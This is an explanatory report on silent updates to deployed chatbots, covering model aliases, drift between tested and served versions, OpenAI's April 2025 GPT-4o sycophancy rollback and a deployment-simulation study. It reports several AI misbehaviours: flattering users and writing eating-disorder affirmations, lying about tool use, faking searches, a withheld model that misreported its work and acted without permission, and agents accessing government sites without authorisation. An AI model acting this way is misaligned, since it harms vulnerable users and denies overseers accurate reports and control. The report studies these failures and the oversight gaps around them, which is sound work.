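# Unannounced updates to deployed AI models: how small changes add up and who measures them

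## What changes in a deployed model, and why small steps matter

Companies keep changing their AI chatbots after release. They retrain the underlying model, rewrite its instructions, adjust how long it reasons before answering and move it to other machines, often without changing the name users see. Published safety test results apply to the version that was tested. Most unannounced updates are minor, and many are improvements. It is unclear whether a series of them can make a model behave differently from what its test results describe, and who would notice if it did.

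### From training run to served system

A chatbot starts as a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set these weights in a very large training run in which the network learns to predict text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant, so developers put it through post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The company first trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much each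 counts. Changing that balance changes how the trained model responds and sometimes what it can do.

Developers can and do repeat post-training without repeating the initial training run. OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it over the next year, all under the same name. The updates all involved new post-training and often combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately.

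At the end of a training round the developer freezes the weights. A frozen, dated copy is a snapshot. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and argues that the freeze is easy to overlook: a test result applies to the product only because the thing tested and the thing shipped are the same. (The coding-tool company Cursor, which retrains a model every few hours, comes close to doing without the freeze.)

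Programmers access a model through an API, a programming interface, and request it by name. Some names permanently refer to one snapshot. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* has five entries for new versions of it between 28 May and 24 November 2026, all with nearly identical wording and no description of what changed. The company recommends its regular model families for serious use, which is sensible because OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page lists no dated version that a customer could keep using.

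Other providers have aliases too. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine of these providers on public disclosure. Five document a way to pin a snapshot, and only two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. The alias deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, went through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

Even a pinned snapshot fixes only the weights, while the answer a user sees comes from the whole served system. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) include in that system the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message), document retrieval, misuse filters, settings, serving software and hardware. From March to May 2026, they sent one fixed prompt, with fixed settings, to six OpenAI model names and recorded the code that OpenAI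 returns with each response to identify the configuration behind it, collecting 69,600 in total. The steadiest name, a snapshot dated May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one accounted for 18.8 per cent of its responses. The alias gpt-4.1 returned 223 different codes. This is good evidence that a dated name does not keep one serving configuration, but weak evidence about behaviour, because OpenAI has not documented exactly what the code covers and many of the differences may only reflect which machines handled the request.

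### Changes that leave the name alone

Some of these changes could amount to a scaling step, while others almost certainly could not. A scaling step is an increase in a model's capabilities, or a change in its behavior, large enough that the results of earlier safety tests no longer apply to it.

- New weights can alter anything, skills and refusals included, and are the obvious candidate. The newsletter *Links for 2026-05-15* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute received a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, under the same name. It completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, work that the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.
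- A new system prompt changes tone, and can change which tools the model uses. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record one edit in January 2026 that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and another in May 2025 that made GPT-4o call its image generator more reliably. A prompt teaches the model no new skill, but it could produce a step in behaviour.
- Reasoning time affects capability directly. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it used the same underlying model as o3 and let it think for longer. The result consistently beat o3 on academic tests. OpenAI referred readers to the o3 system card, its published safety report, for the safety details. The product had a new name, so nobody could call it silent, but a provider could turn the same dial under an old one.
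- Routing decides which model receives a request. In October 2025 OpenAI stopped sending the sensitive parts of some ChatGPT conversations to its reasoning models and sent them to an updated GPT-5 Instant, which it said did equally well on such questions. For a user in distress, that is a different model under the same product name.
- Compression stores the weights with less numerical precision to save memory and can cost some accuracy. Abraham and Bucknall found one hosting company in seven that discloses the precision it uses. A loss of quality is the likelier result here, though a loss could also affect refusals.
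- Hardware and serving software should in principle change only speed, as when OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent faster in February 2026 with the weights unchanged. Bugs spoil the principle. In September 2026 the company fixed a fault in image encoding that had degraded two GPT-6 models. Their results on visual tasks improved, computer use among them, and OpenAI advised affected customers to rerun their evaluations.

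A rule requiring new tests only when the weights change would miss many changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing an update in the full configuration users will get, including its memory, tool policies and workflows.

### Degrees of silence

Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent when it materially affects what users see and is not publicly disclosed. Under a broader definition, an update is silent if it comes without a new model name or a published evaluation, and updates can be silent to different degrees. The broader definition is more useful for judging safety because a release note can disclose a change without showing whether earlier test results still hold.

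In the most extreme cases, the provider gives no notice when it changes a model. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on two settings because users seemed to prefer faster answers, and accidentally shortened it on a third, called Extended. OpenAI did not mention the changes in its notes until 4 February, when it explained them and restored Extended. For more than three weeks, people who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it. Outsiders know about this case because OpenAI eventually told them, so it is hard to guess how many similar cases there are.

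Some release notes contain almost no information. In November 2024, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o mini and specified only which users would get it. Developers may omit details for reasons other than secrecy. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. If so, OpenAI itself did not fully know what it had changed.

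In the mildest case, the developer describes a specific change but publishes no evaluation of it. In May 2026 OpenAI described an updated GPT-5.5 Instant as easier to read, with fewer overlong or bullet-heavy answers, but gave no test results. Its note of 25 April 2025 on GPT-4o was also specific but included no evaluation, and OpenAI withdrew that update within days because the model's answers had become too flattering.

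Seven of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish quantitative safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the system now in use is the one that was tested.

### The argument for small steps

All of this matters to customers and researchers in any case, but it matters more if one accepts an argument about AI systems far more capable than today's. *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* restates it from Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of lethalities, a well-known catalogue of reasons to expect disaster. The argument is that alignment, the work of making an AI's aims match its makers' intentions, has to succeed on the first try at a dangerous level of capability. Engineers normally learn from failures, but a failure at that level would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it.

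*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* proposes making each increase in capability so small that any failure is survivable and developers can learn from it. Every plan for aligning superhuman AI extrapolates from weaker systems, so the essay recommends shortening the extrapolation by testing only models slightly more powerful than the last. Ideally, developers would train no new model until the current one is adequately aligned and they understand why. The essay also calls for strong defences against the failures that will happen anyway, and concedes that competition between developers would have to ease a lot first.

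Parts of this thinking already appear in company plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan, which relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capability makes no large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This allows the company to test its approach as it goes, though the assumption places no limit on how fast capability grows in calendar time. Anthropic's alignment researchers describe a cycle of testing and repair that continues into deployment and returns to an earlier stage if monitoring turns up substantial warning signs. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes the hope that a trustworthy AI will replace human researchers and solve the remaining problems. In one version, each generation of AI only has to align a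 slightly more capable successor.

Skeptics deny that small steps remove the problem. A commenter on *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* describes a gap between a state in which people can observe their failures and one in which "failure kills the observer". Even if people cross that gap gradually, they still have to rely afterward on lessons they learned before crossing it. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares the problem to that of King Lear, who had to use his daughters' behavior before they held power to judge how they would treat him afterward. *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a commentary on the DeepMind paper, calls the reliance on continuity "scary as all hell".

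There are two decent replies. In the discussion *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* (FOOM is slang for sudden runaway self-improvement), one participant objects that no other field treats safety as all or nothing; engineers make steady progress on car safety without ever solving it once and for all. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* points out that a try without a second chance is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely.

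The disagreement comes down to whether dangerous behaviour shows itself in some mild form before it becomes dangerous. If it does, small steps buy a great deal. If a system behaves well until it has the power not to, they buy much less. Either way the safeguard needs certain things in order to work at all:

1. Each step can be identified. A failure teaches something only if someone can tell which change produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim "unbound" when nobody can later recover the configuration it was about. The claim may be perfectly true of some system, without anyone knowing which.
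2. Each step is tested before the next. Otherwise a fault in one version becomes part of the starting point for its successor, and by the time trouble appears there are several suspects.
3. The size of a step is measured from the last tested state. Comparing each version only with its predecessor lets many small differences pass one at a time.

A simple statistic from *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, makes the last condition precise. Let $k_i(x)$ be the kind of outcome that version $i$ gives for request $x$, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case on to someone else. The drift between one version and the next is the share of requests on which the outcome differs. Written for any two versions $i$ and $j$, with $x$ picked at random from a set of test requests, that is

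$$D_{i,j} = P\big(k_j(x) \neq k_i(x)\big).$$

Now call the last fully tested version 0 and the current one $n$. Any request with a different outcome under the two must have changed at one of the steps between them at least, so

$$D_{0,n} \le D_{0,1} + D_{1,2} + \dots + D_{n-1,n}.$$

The total change can be as large as the sum of the steps, or zero if later updates undo earlier ones. Measuring each step separately does not show the total, so someone has to compare version $n$ with version 0 directly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly suggests keeping models that learn during use within a measurable distance of their evaluated state, and re-evaluating them automatically when they move too far from it. *RADE* acknowledges that the statistic registers a switch from refusing to answering but stays at zero when a worse answer replaces a good one.

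The sources above discuss new generations of models. Whether their conditions apply to updates of a model already on sale depends on how much such updates can change. The conditions also don't require publication, so a developer could meet all of them privately. OpenAI does run capability tests, safety tests and small user trials on its candidates before launch. A developer that doesn't announce an update may still have tested it carefully, but outsiders can't tell whether it did any testing at all.

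### The case for frequent releases

Many engineers would say that the danger lies in large, infrequent updates. If a developer ships one update a year with hundreds of changes in it, any problem has hundreds of possible causes, and reverting the update means giving up a year of improvements. With weekly updates, there are only a handful of possible causes, and reverting loses a week of work. *Incremental shipping*, a blog post by the software company Hex, describes how the online-shop company Shopify replaced its storefront code piece by piece alongside the old version and so avoided a "risky big-bang transition".

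In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. The company had meant only to improve the length of responses, but its automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. OpenAI could respond quickly because it had only one recent change to suspect. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a system that goes through a round of improvement about once a week, tries new behaviour on low-traffic tasks first and keeps earlier versions in case it needs to revert.

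Delaying an update can also harm users. The October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant was meant to help the model recognise users in mental distress, and every week of extra review would have left those users with the older behaviour. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) accepts that stricter checks slow down beneficial updates, and proposes matching the checks to the stakes, with strict ones for tools that can do serious damage and looser ones for assistants that only read.

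A provider also cannot test for every customer's purpose. In 2023 OpenAI acknowledged that a new version may do worse on some tasks even when most measures improve, and gave this as its reason for letting customers pin a version. A user quotes the passage in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes that businesses building on a model set their own rules for its behaviour, test updates against them and block any that fail. This works only where the business can refuse the update, and if an alias has no dated version behind it, the business has no fixed version to use instead.

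This argument is strong, and probably right for ordinary faults. But frequent release works in software because of habits that hosted AI has only partly adopted. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, names each saved state with a hash, a short string computed from its contents, so that different states don't share a name. Developers also run tests before release and keep the old copy available. LinkedIn's system likewise promotes lasting knowledge only once it has been versioned and evaluated. These practices meet the same conditions of identification and testing described earlier. There is no technical barrier to identification in hosted AI. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Replicate already gives each deployed model a content hash and keeps old versions callable.

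Comparing an update with the last tested state takes more deliberate effort than comparing it with last week's release, which is the natural choice when releases are weekly. Rerunning a fixed set of tests from the original evaluation at every update would provide much of this comparison, and *RADE* recommends keeping such a set alongside fresh tests. Whatever the release schedule, rollback restores the old model but does not undo what the new one did while it was running.

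## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter its users. AI researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. The episode is probably the best-documented case of a small update going wrong, because OpenAI published an unusually frank account of its review process and reporters later interviewed more than 40 of its current and former employees.

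### Five days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, short explanation. In a three-sentence release note on 25 April, OpenAI wrote that it had improved how GPT-4o saves memories and solves technical problems, and that it had made "subtle changes to the way it responds, making it more proactive". OpenAI added that it hoped users would agree the model felt more intuitive.

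*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another user invented a story about saving a toaster from a runaway trolley by sacrificing three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT defended the choice. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects several such exchanges. In a more worrying one, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, and ChatGPT wrote some.

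OpenAI watched usage data and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, which worked quickly because it needed no retraining. On Monday OpenAI began restoring an older version of the model. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Free users had the older model back overnight, and Altman, its chief executive, expected paying users to follow later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

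In under a week, a user who never changed a setting could have talked to the old model, the new one, the new one with corrective instructions, and then an old one again, all under the name GPT-4o.

### The version that came back

Sources disagree about which older version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a snapshot from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries name a version from late March 2025, known inside the company as GG (the withdrawn update was HH). OpenAI described the restored model only as "the previous GPT-4o version".

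The newspaper is almost certainly right. OpenAI's release notes list an update to GPT-4o on 27 March, and on 29 April the company wrote that it had reverted only the most recent update. The confusion may come from how OpenAI named the March version. The company had put it in the API under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest and promised a dated name later, so anyone looking for an earlier dated snapshot would have had to go back past the March version.

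GG, the version OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. After the rollback Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because it had brought gains in maths, science and coding, which the company would have lost by going back further. Reverting to the previous version would have been easier to justify if only the latest update had been bad, but the problem had started at least one update earlier.

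Signs of the problem had appeared in March, weeks before HH, when Altman and other executives received a series of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it.

### How good changes made a bad model

The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI initially thought that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

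The clearest cause was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI said that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

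A small invented example shows how changes can pass separately and fail together. Suppose a user shows the model a bad business plan. The model can answer frankly or flatter, and training strengthens whichever answer earns the higher reward. The primary signal gives the frank answer 8 points and the flattering one 4. Developers then consider three new signals. Each is useful on other requests, but on this one each happens to give the frank answer 4 points and the flattering one 8. Each new signal would get a fifth of the total weight, taken from the primary signal. If $w$ is the combined weight of the new signals, the frank answer leads by

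$$m(w) = 4(1-w) - 4w = 4 - 8w.$$

| New signals added | Weight $w$ | Lead of the frank answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4.0 |
| one | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| two | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| three | 0.6 | −0.8 |

Any one of the three is harmless by itself, because the frank answer still wins comfortably. Add all three and training starts to reward flattery. Someone who tests each change alone, and looks only at which answer the model prefers, will see no difference at all in any of the three tests. (The example is simpler than the real case. Of the changes OpenAI named, it described only the feedback data as a reward signal.)

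The inequality in the previous section doesn't apply here, because it covers only changes measured in sequence, each against the version before it. If developers instead measure every change against the same starting version, three changes can each show zero difference and still completely reverse the model's behavior when combined.

OpenAI tested the changes together before release, which is the obvious way to catch problems with the combination. Their combined effect therefore helps to explain how the model became sycophantic, but not why the company released it.

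### Why four kinds of review did not stop it

The new model's results generally looked good on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. None of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy specifically, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, already listed it as something to avoid. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Anthropic's researchers also warned that year that reinforcement learning from human feedback might encourage sycophancy.

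The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on malicious users seeking help to do harm, and OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Excessive agreement with an ordinary user does not fit well into either category. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them mostly to track progress, not to block a release. It reserved tests of severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, for models that might be at the frontier of capability, and it did not say whether it had run them on this update.

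Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. The company picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them on a small number of users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of the new model, called HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily when using it.

These tests do not seem to be an independent check, because OpenAI trained the model partly on thumbs-up data and then judged it partly by thumbs-up data. If users reward flattery, they will do so in both places, and a good result in the trial may only confirm that the training worked. Choosing the candidate that users liked most adds to the problem, because it would tend to select a flattering one even if the candidates differed in flattery only by chance.

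Only the human spot checks gave a warning. Experienced staff talk with each candidate model before launch, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to three employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. In that case, some employees had recognized the problem, but no procedure required anyone to act on it.

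OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable test results and the unease of a few expert testers. It went with the test results and later called this "the wrong call". Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, also thought the biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. That seems right but incomplete, because the testers' unease would have been much harder to overrule if the company had also had a sycophancy score. The deeper mistake was to act as if the model had passed a sycophancy test when nobody had written one.

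### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its longer explanation on 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It said it would let problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, block a release even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to announce updates "whether 'subtle' or not" and explain known limitations, and it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try some models early.

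OpenAI has done worst at keeping its promise about announcements. On 6 June 2025, five weeks after the promise, it withdrew the o4-mini snapshot described in the previous section. It had not mentioned that snapshot in its model release notes until it announced the removal. It also cut thinking time in January 2026 without announcing the change. The company did list known limitations for a voice update in June 2025, including occasional sounds resembling advertisements or background music. But its notes on updates to the Instant models in February, March and May 2026 describe improvements and no limitations.

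OpenAI's detection was better in the o4-mini case. It had relied heavily on user complaints to identify the problem with HH, whereas its own content flags alerted it to the one with o4-mini. This improvement may not extend to overly agreeable answers, because flags work for material that a filter already recognises, and a polite, agreeable answer contains nothing that an ordinary content filter would detect. OpenAI did not say what kind of content had set off the flags.

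Later events also suggest that the pull towards pleasing users persisted. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrases are a much milder fault than sycophancy, but a company might also expect them in a product tuned for attention.

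In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This is the best evidence that behaviour can now block a launch. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports an interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI held the model back even though it was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone, whereas in April 2025 the company had chosen the more attractive model.

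*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls the decision a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not release the model. Zeff's account supports Ray's, because Zeff reports that the company intended to work on the safety of future models instead.

OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful apart from the lesson of 2025, so that lesson alone may not explain its decision. It had paused some training for two weeks and raised its alignment thresholds after a security incident in July 2026 involving its agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Beaumont reports that it paused training of its most advanced models again in the week before the Astra announcement, after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. The announcement came a day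 before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. GPT-6.1 Astra was also a major release with its own name and a good deal of attention on it, so we can infer little from the decision about how OpenAI would treat a disappointing result for a routine update to an existing model.

### Simulating a release before it happens

The most substantial work on the blind spots came in the summer of 2026. In June, the company announced a way of forecasting how often a new model will misbehave, in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The full details are in a paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The procedure is simple:

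1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have another AI model count how many fall into each known category.
4. After release, count the same categories in real conversations and compare them with the forecast.

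This avoids some weaknesses of ordinary test sets. The sample reflects what people actually ask, so nobody has to guess which questions will cause trouble. The model is also less likely to recognise that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled as tests 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations, 5.4 per cent of the real ones and close to 100 per cent of those from conventional evaluations.

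The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the real outcomes, although it had improved the simulation after the model's release. The team measured accuracy by dividing the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller, so a perfect forecast scores 1. The median across all forecasts was 1.5.

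The method also predicted well whether forbidden content would become more or less common. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The simulation did less well against the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but had no overall advantage by the team's main statistical measure. In the categories that changed a lot, it was closer in 8 of 11. These categories matter most for an update, because a forecast of no change can't identify a change that should stop a launch.

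Whether it would have caught HH is unclear, because none of the 20 categories is sycophancy. The two nearest are emotional reliance, where the model encourages an unhealthy dependence on itself, and mental health, where the model reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. The table gives the results per 100,000 replies for these two categories and three others.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
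|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Using the simulation, the team correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. But in the two categories closest to the problems of the April 2025 update, they predicted a slight fall and the rate rose. Encouragement of emotional reliance became about two and a half times as common. The largest error, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real service, and they expect to be able to reduce those differences.

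The search for unfamiliar faults might do better than the fixed categories. Applied in retrospect, it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it to users. But that is one success with a fairly common behaviour, and the search looked only for what the team regarded as misalignment. An auditor who came across a flattering reply would still have to recognise it as a fault, which the 2025 testers had trouble doing.

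The simulation has two further limits in detecting this kind of harm. It generates only one reply per conversation, and any earlier replies come from the old model, so it cannot show whether the candidate would gradually lead a person astray over many turns. (Preliminary trials with several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.) The method also cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a one in ten chance of containing it.

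Besides the forecasts, the study collected real-world rates of harassing content. These were 32.0 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5, 70.4 for GPT-5.1, 56.0 for GPT-5.2 and 63.4 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's rate was about 13 per cent higher than its predecessor's but twice GPT-5's, so the size of the increase depends heavily on the version chosen for comparison. People's requests also changed over those months, so the models may not be responsible for the whole increase.

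For the typical category, the rate varied more during the life of one named model than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during that time, and usage shifted, so nobody can yet say how much of this variation comes from unannounced updates. The largest changes came with new models, but the variation within models is a good reason to run the simulation on routine updates too, which the method allows. The published results are for named releases. By September 2026 OpenAI had also run GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which it received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

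### A quick recovery or a lucky one

People who favour learning from small failures can see the April update as a survivable one that OpenAI handled well, without anyone having to foresee every problem. OpenAI noticed the fault within three days of completing the rollout and had a working older version to return to. It identified a plausible cause, told the public about it and changed its procedures.

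GG is a problem for this view. GG and HH had the same fault to different degrees, so comparing them is unusually useful. HH was so absurd that people posted screenshots of it for fun, and it lasted less than a week. GG had been in service for about a month when HH replaced it, and OpenAI brought GG back afterward. OpenAI's release notes list no further retraining of GPT-4o before GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August.

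The company was poorly placed to notice the milder version. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress. A small A/B test could not have detected that distress either. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. At that rate, a hypothetical trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. That is too few to shift an average satisfaction score, and some of them might well have been giving the model a thumbs-up.

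Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 cases in which someone went through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and nine others ended up in hospital. These cases do not show how much harm GG did, because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT and some would have had a crisis anyway. They also cannot be attributed to the April update. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide that month, had been talking to ChatGPT about it since March. But according to the newspaper, most of the harm occurred across the spring and summer, long after the rollback had removed the conspicuous version.

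So the second reading, that OpenAI caught HH because it was conspicuous, fits the evidence better. The reassuring reading holds for faults that somebody is already measuring, as with o4-mini, or that are obvious enough for users to detect themselves. GG was neither measured nor obvious, and a fault of that kind can survive a rollback because it is already present in the version the company regards as normal.

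## Large upgrades under unchanged names: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored after withdrawing the flattering April update, was itself a large upgrade. Users rated it above GPT-4.5, a separately named model that OpenAI had released a month earlier as its largest yet. DeepSeek and Anthropic have also each made big improvements to a model without renaming it. The amount of safety testing varied widely across these upgrades.

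### Twenty-one months of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT from May 2024 to February 2026. OpenAI described most of its updates in a few sentences, so their size has to be judged from outsiders' test scores, which are incomplete. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* lists the first version at 128 on an index that combines more than 42 benchmarks, but the research group has no score for the January 2025 version. The most useful series of scores comes from Aider, an open-source coding assistant whose developers test models on 225 difficult programming exercises in six languages. The table also includes one result from Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes.

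| Date | What OpenAI announced | Outside score |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Launch | Epoch index 128 |
| 12 August 2024 | A version that users "tend to prefer", with no details | Aider 23% (API snapshot of 6 August) |
| 3 September 2024 | Better use of uploaded files and memory | none |
| 20 November 2024 | More natural writing, better work with files; paid plans only | Aider 18% (API snapshot) |
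| 29 January 2025 | Knowledge extended from November 2023 to June 2024; better at images, maths and science; more emoji | Aider 27% |
| 27 March 2025 | Better at instructions and coding; fewer emoji | Aider 45%; Arena 30 points above January |
| 25 April 2025 | Better memory and problem-solving, "more proactive"; withdrawn from 28 April | none |
| 12 May 2025 | System prompt edited so that image generation works more reliably | none |
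| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default; GPT-4o returns as an option for paying users on 12 August | none |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired from ChatGPT, still available in the API | none |

OpenAI has said it made five major updates in the first year. The table lists six between August 2024 and April 2025, so the company presumably regarded one as minor. There may also have been a seventh. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Jan 2025)* gives the Aider score of 27 per cent to the January version, but Aider's own list gives the same score to a version dated 15 February. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4o (ChatGPT) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* also lists 15 February as a release date, but OpenAI's notes have no entry for that day. Either OpenAI shipped an update it didn't list, or outsiders gave one model two dates. The discrepancy shows how hard it is to reconstruct a model's history when its versions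 share a name.

When GPT-4o was updated in March, Willison (2025) complained in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that the only release notes for a significant upgrade were a single tweet (OpenAI's fuller note carries the same date). The developer changelog had no entry, although the alias developers used, chatgpt-4o-latest, had already moved to the new version. Willison said this made the alias risky to build software on.

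The update reached users in stages. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils the enhanced GPT-4o model, offering several improvements for ChatGPT users* (2025) reports that paying users had it immediately and free users were to get it over the following weeks, so for a while two people using "GPT-4o" could be using different models. In *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who asked the company reports that custom GPTs, the specialised chatbots that customers build on top of ChatGPT, had also moved to the new version. The makers of these chatbots had changed nothing, but any testing they had done before the update was on an older model.

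### What a 30-point gain means

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer, and only then does the site reveal which models wrote them. Arena turns a very large number of such votes into one score per model. Only the differences between scores matter. If model A leads model B by $d$ points, then, leaving ties aside, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

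$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

The March version of GPT-4o scored 30 points higher than the January version, which implies that people comparing the two would prefer the March version $1/(1 + 10^{-0.075})$, or about 54 per cent, of the time.

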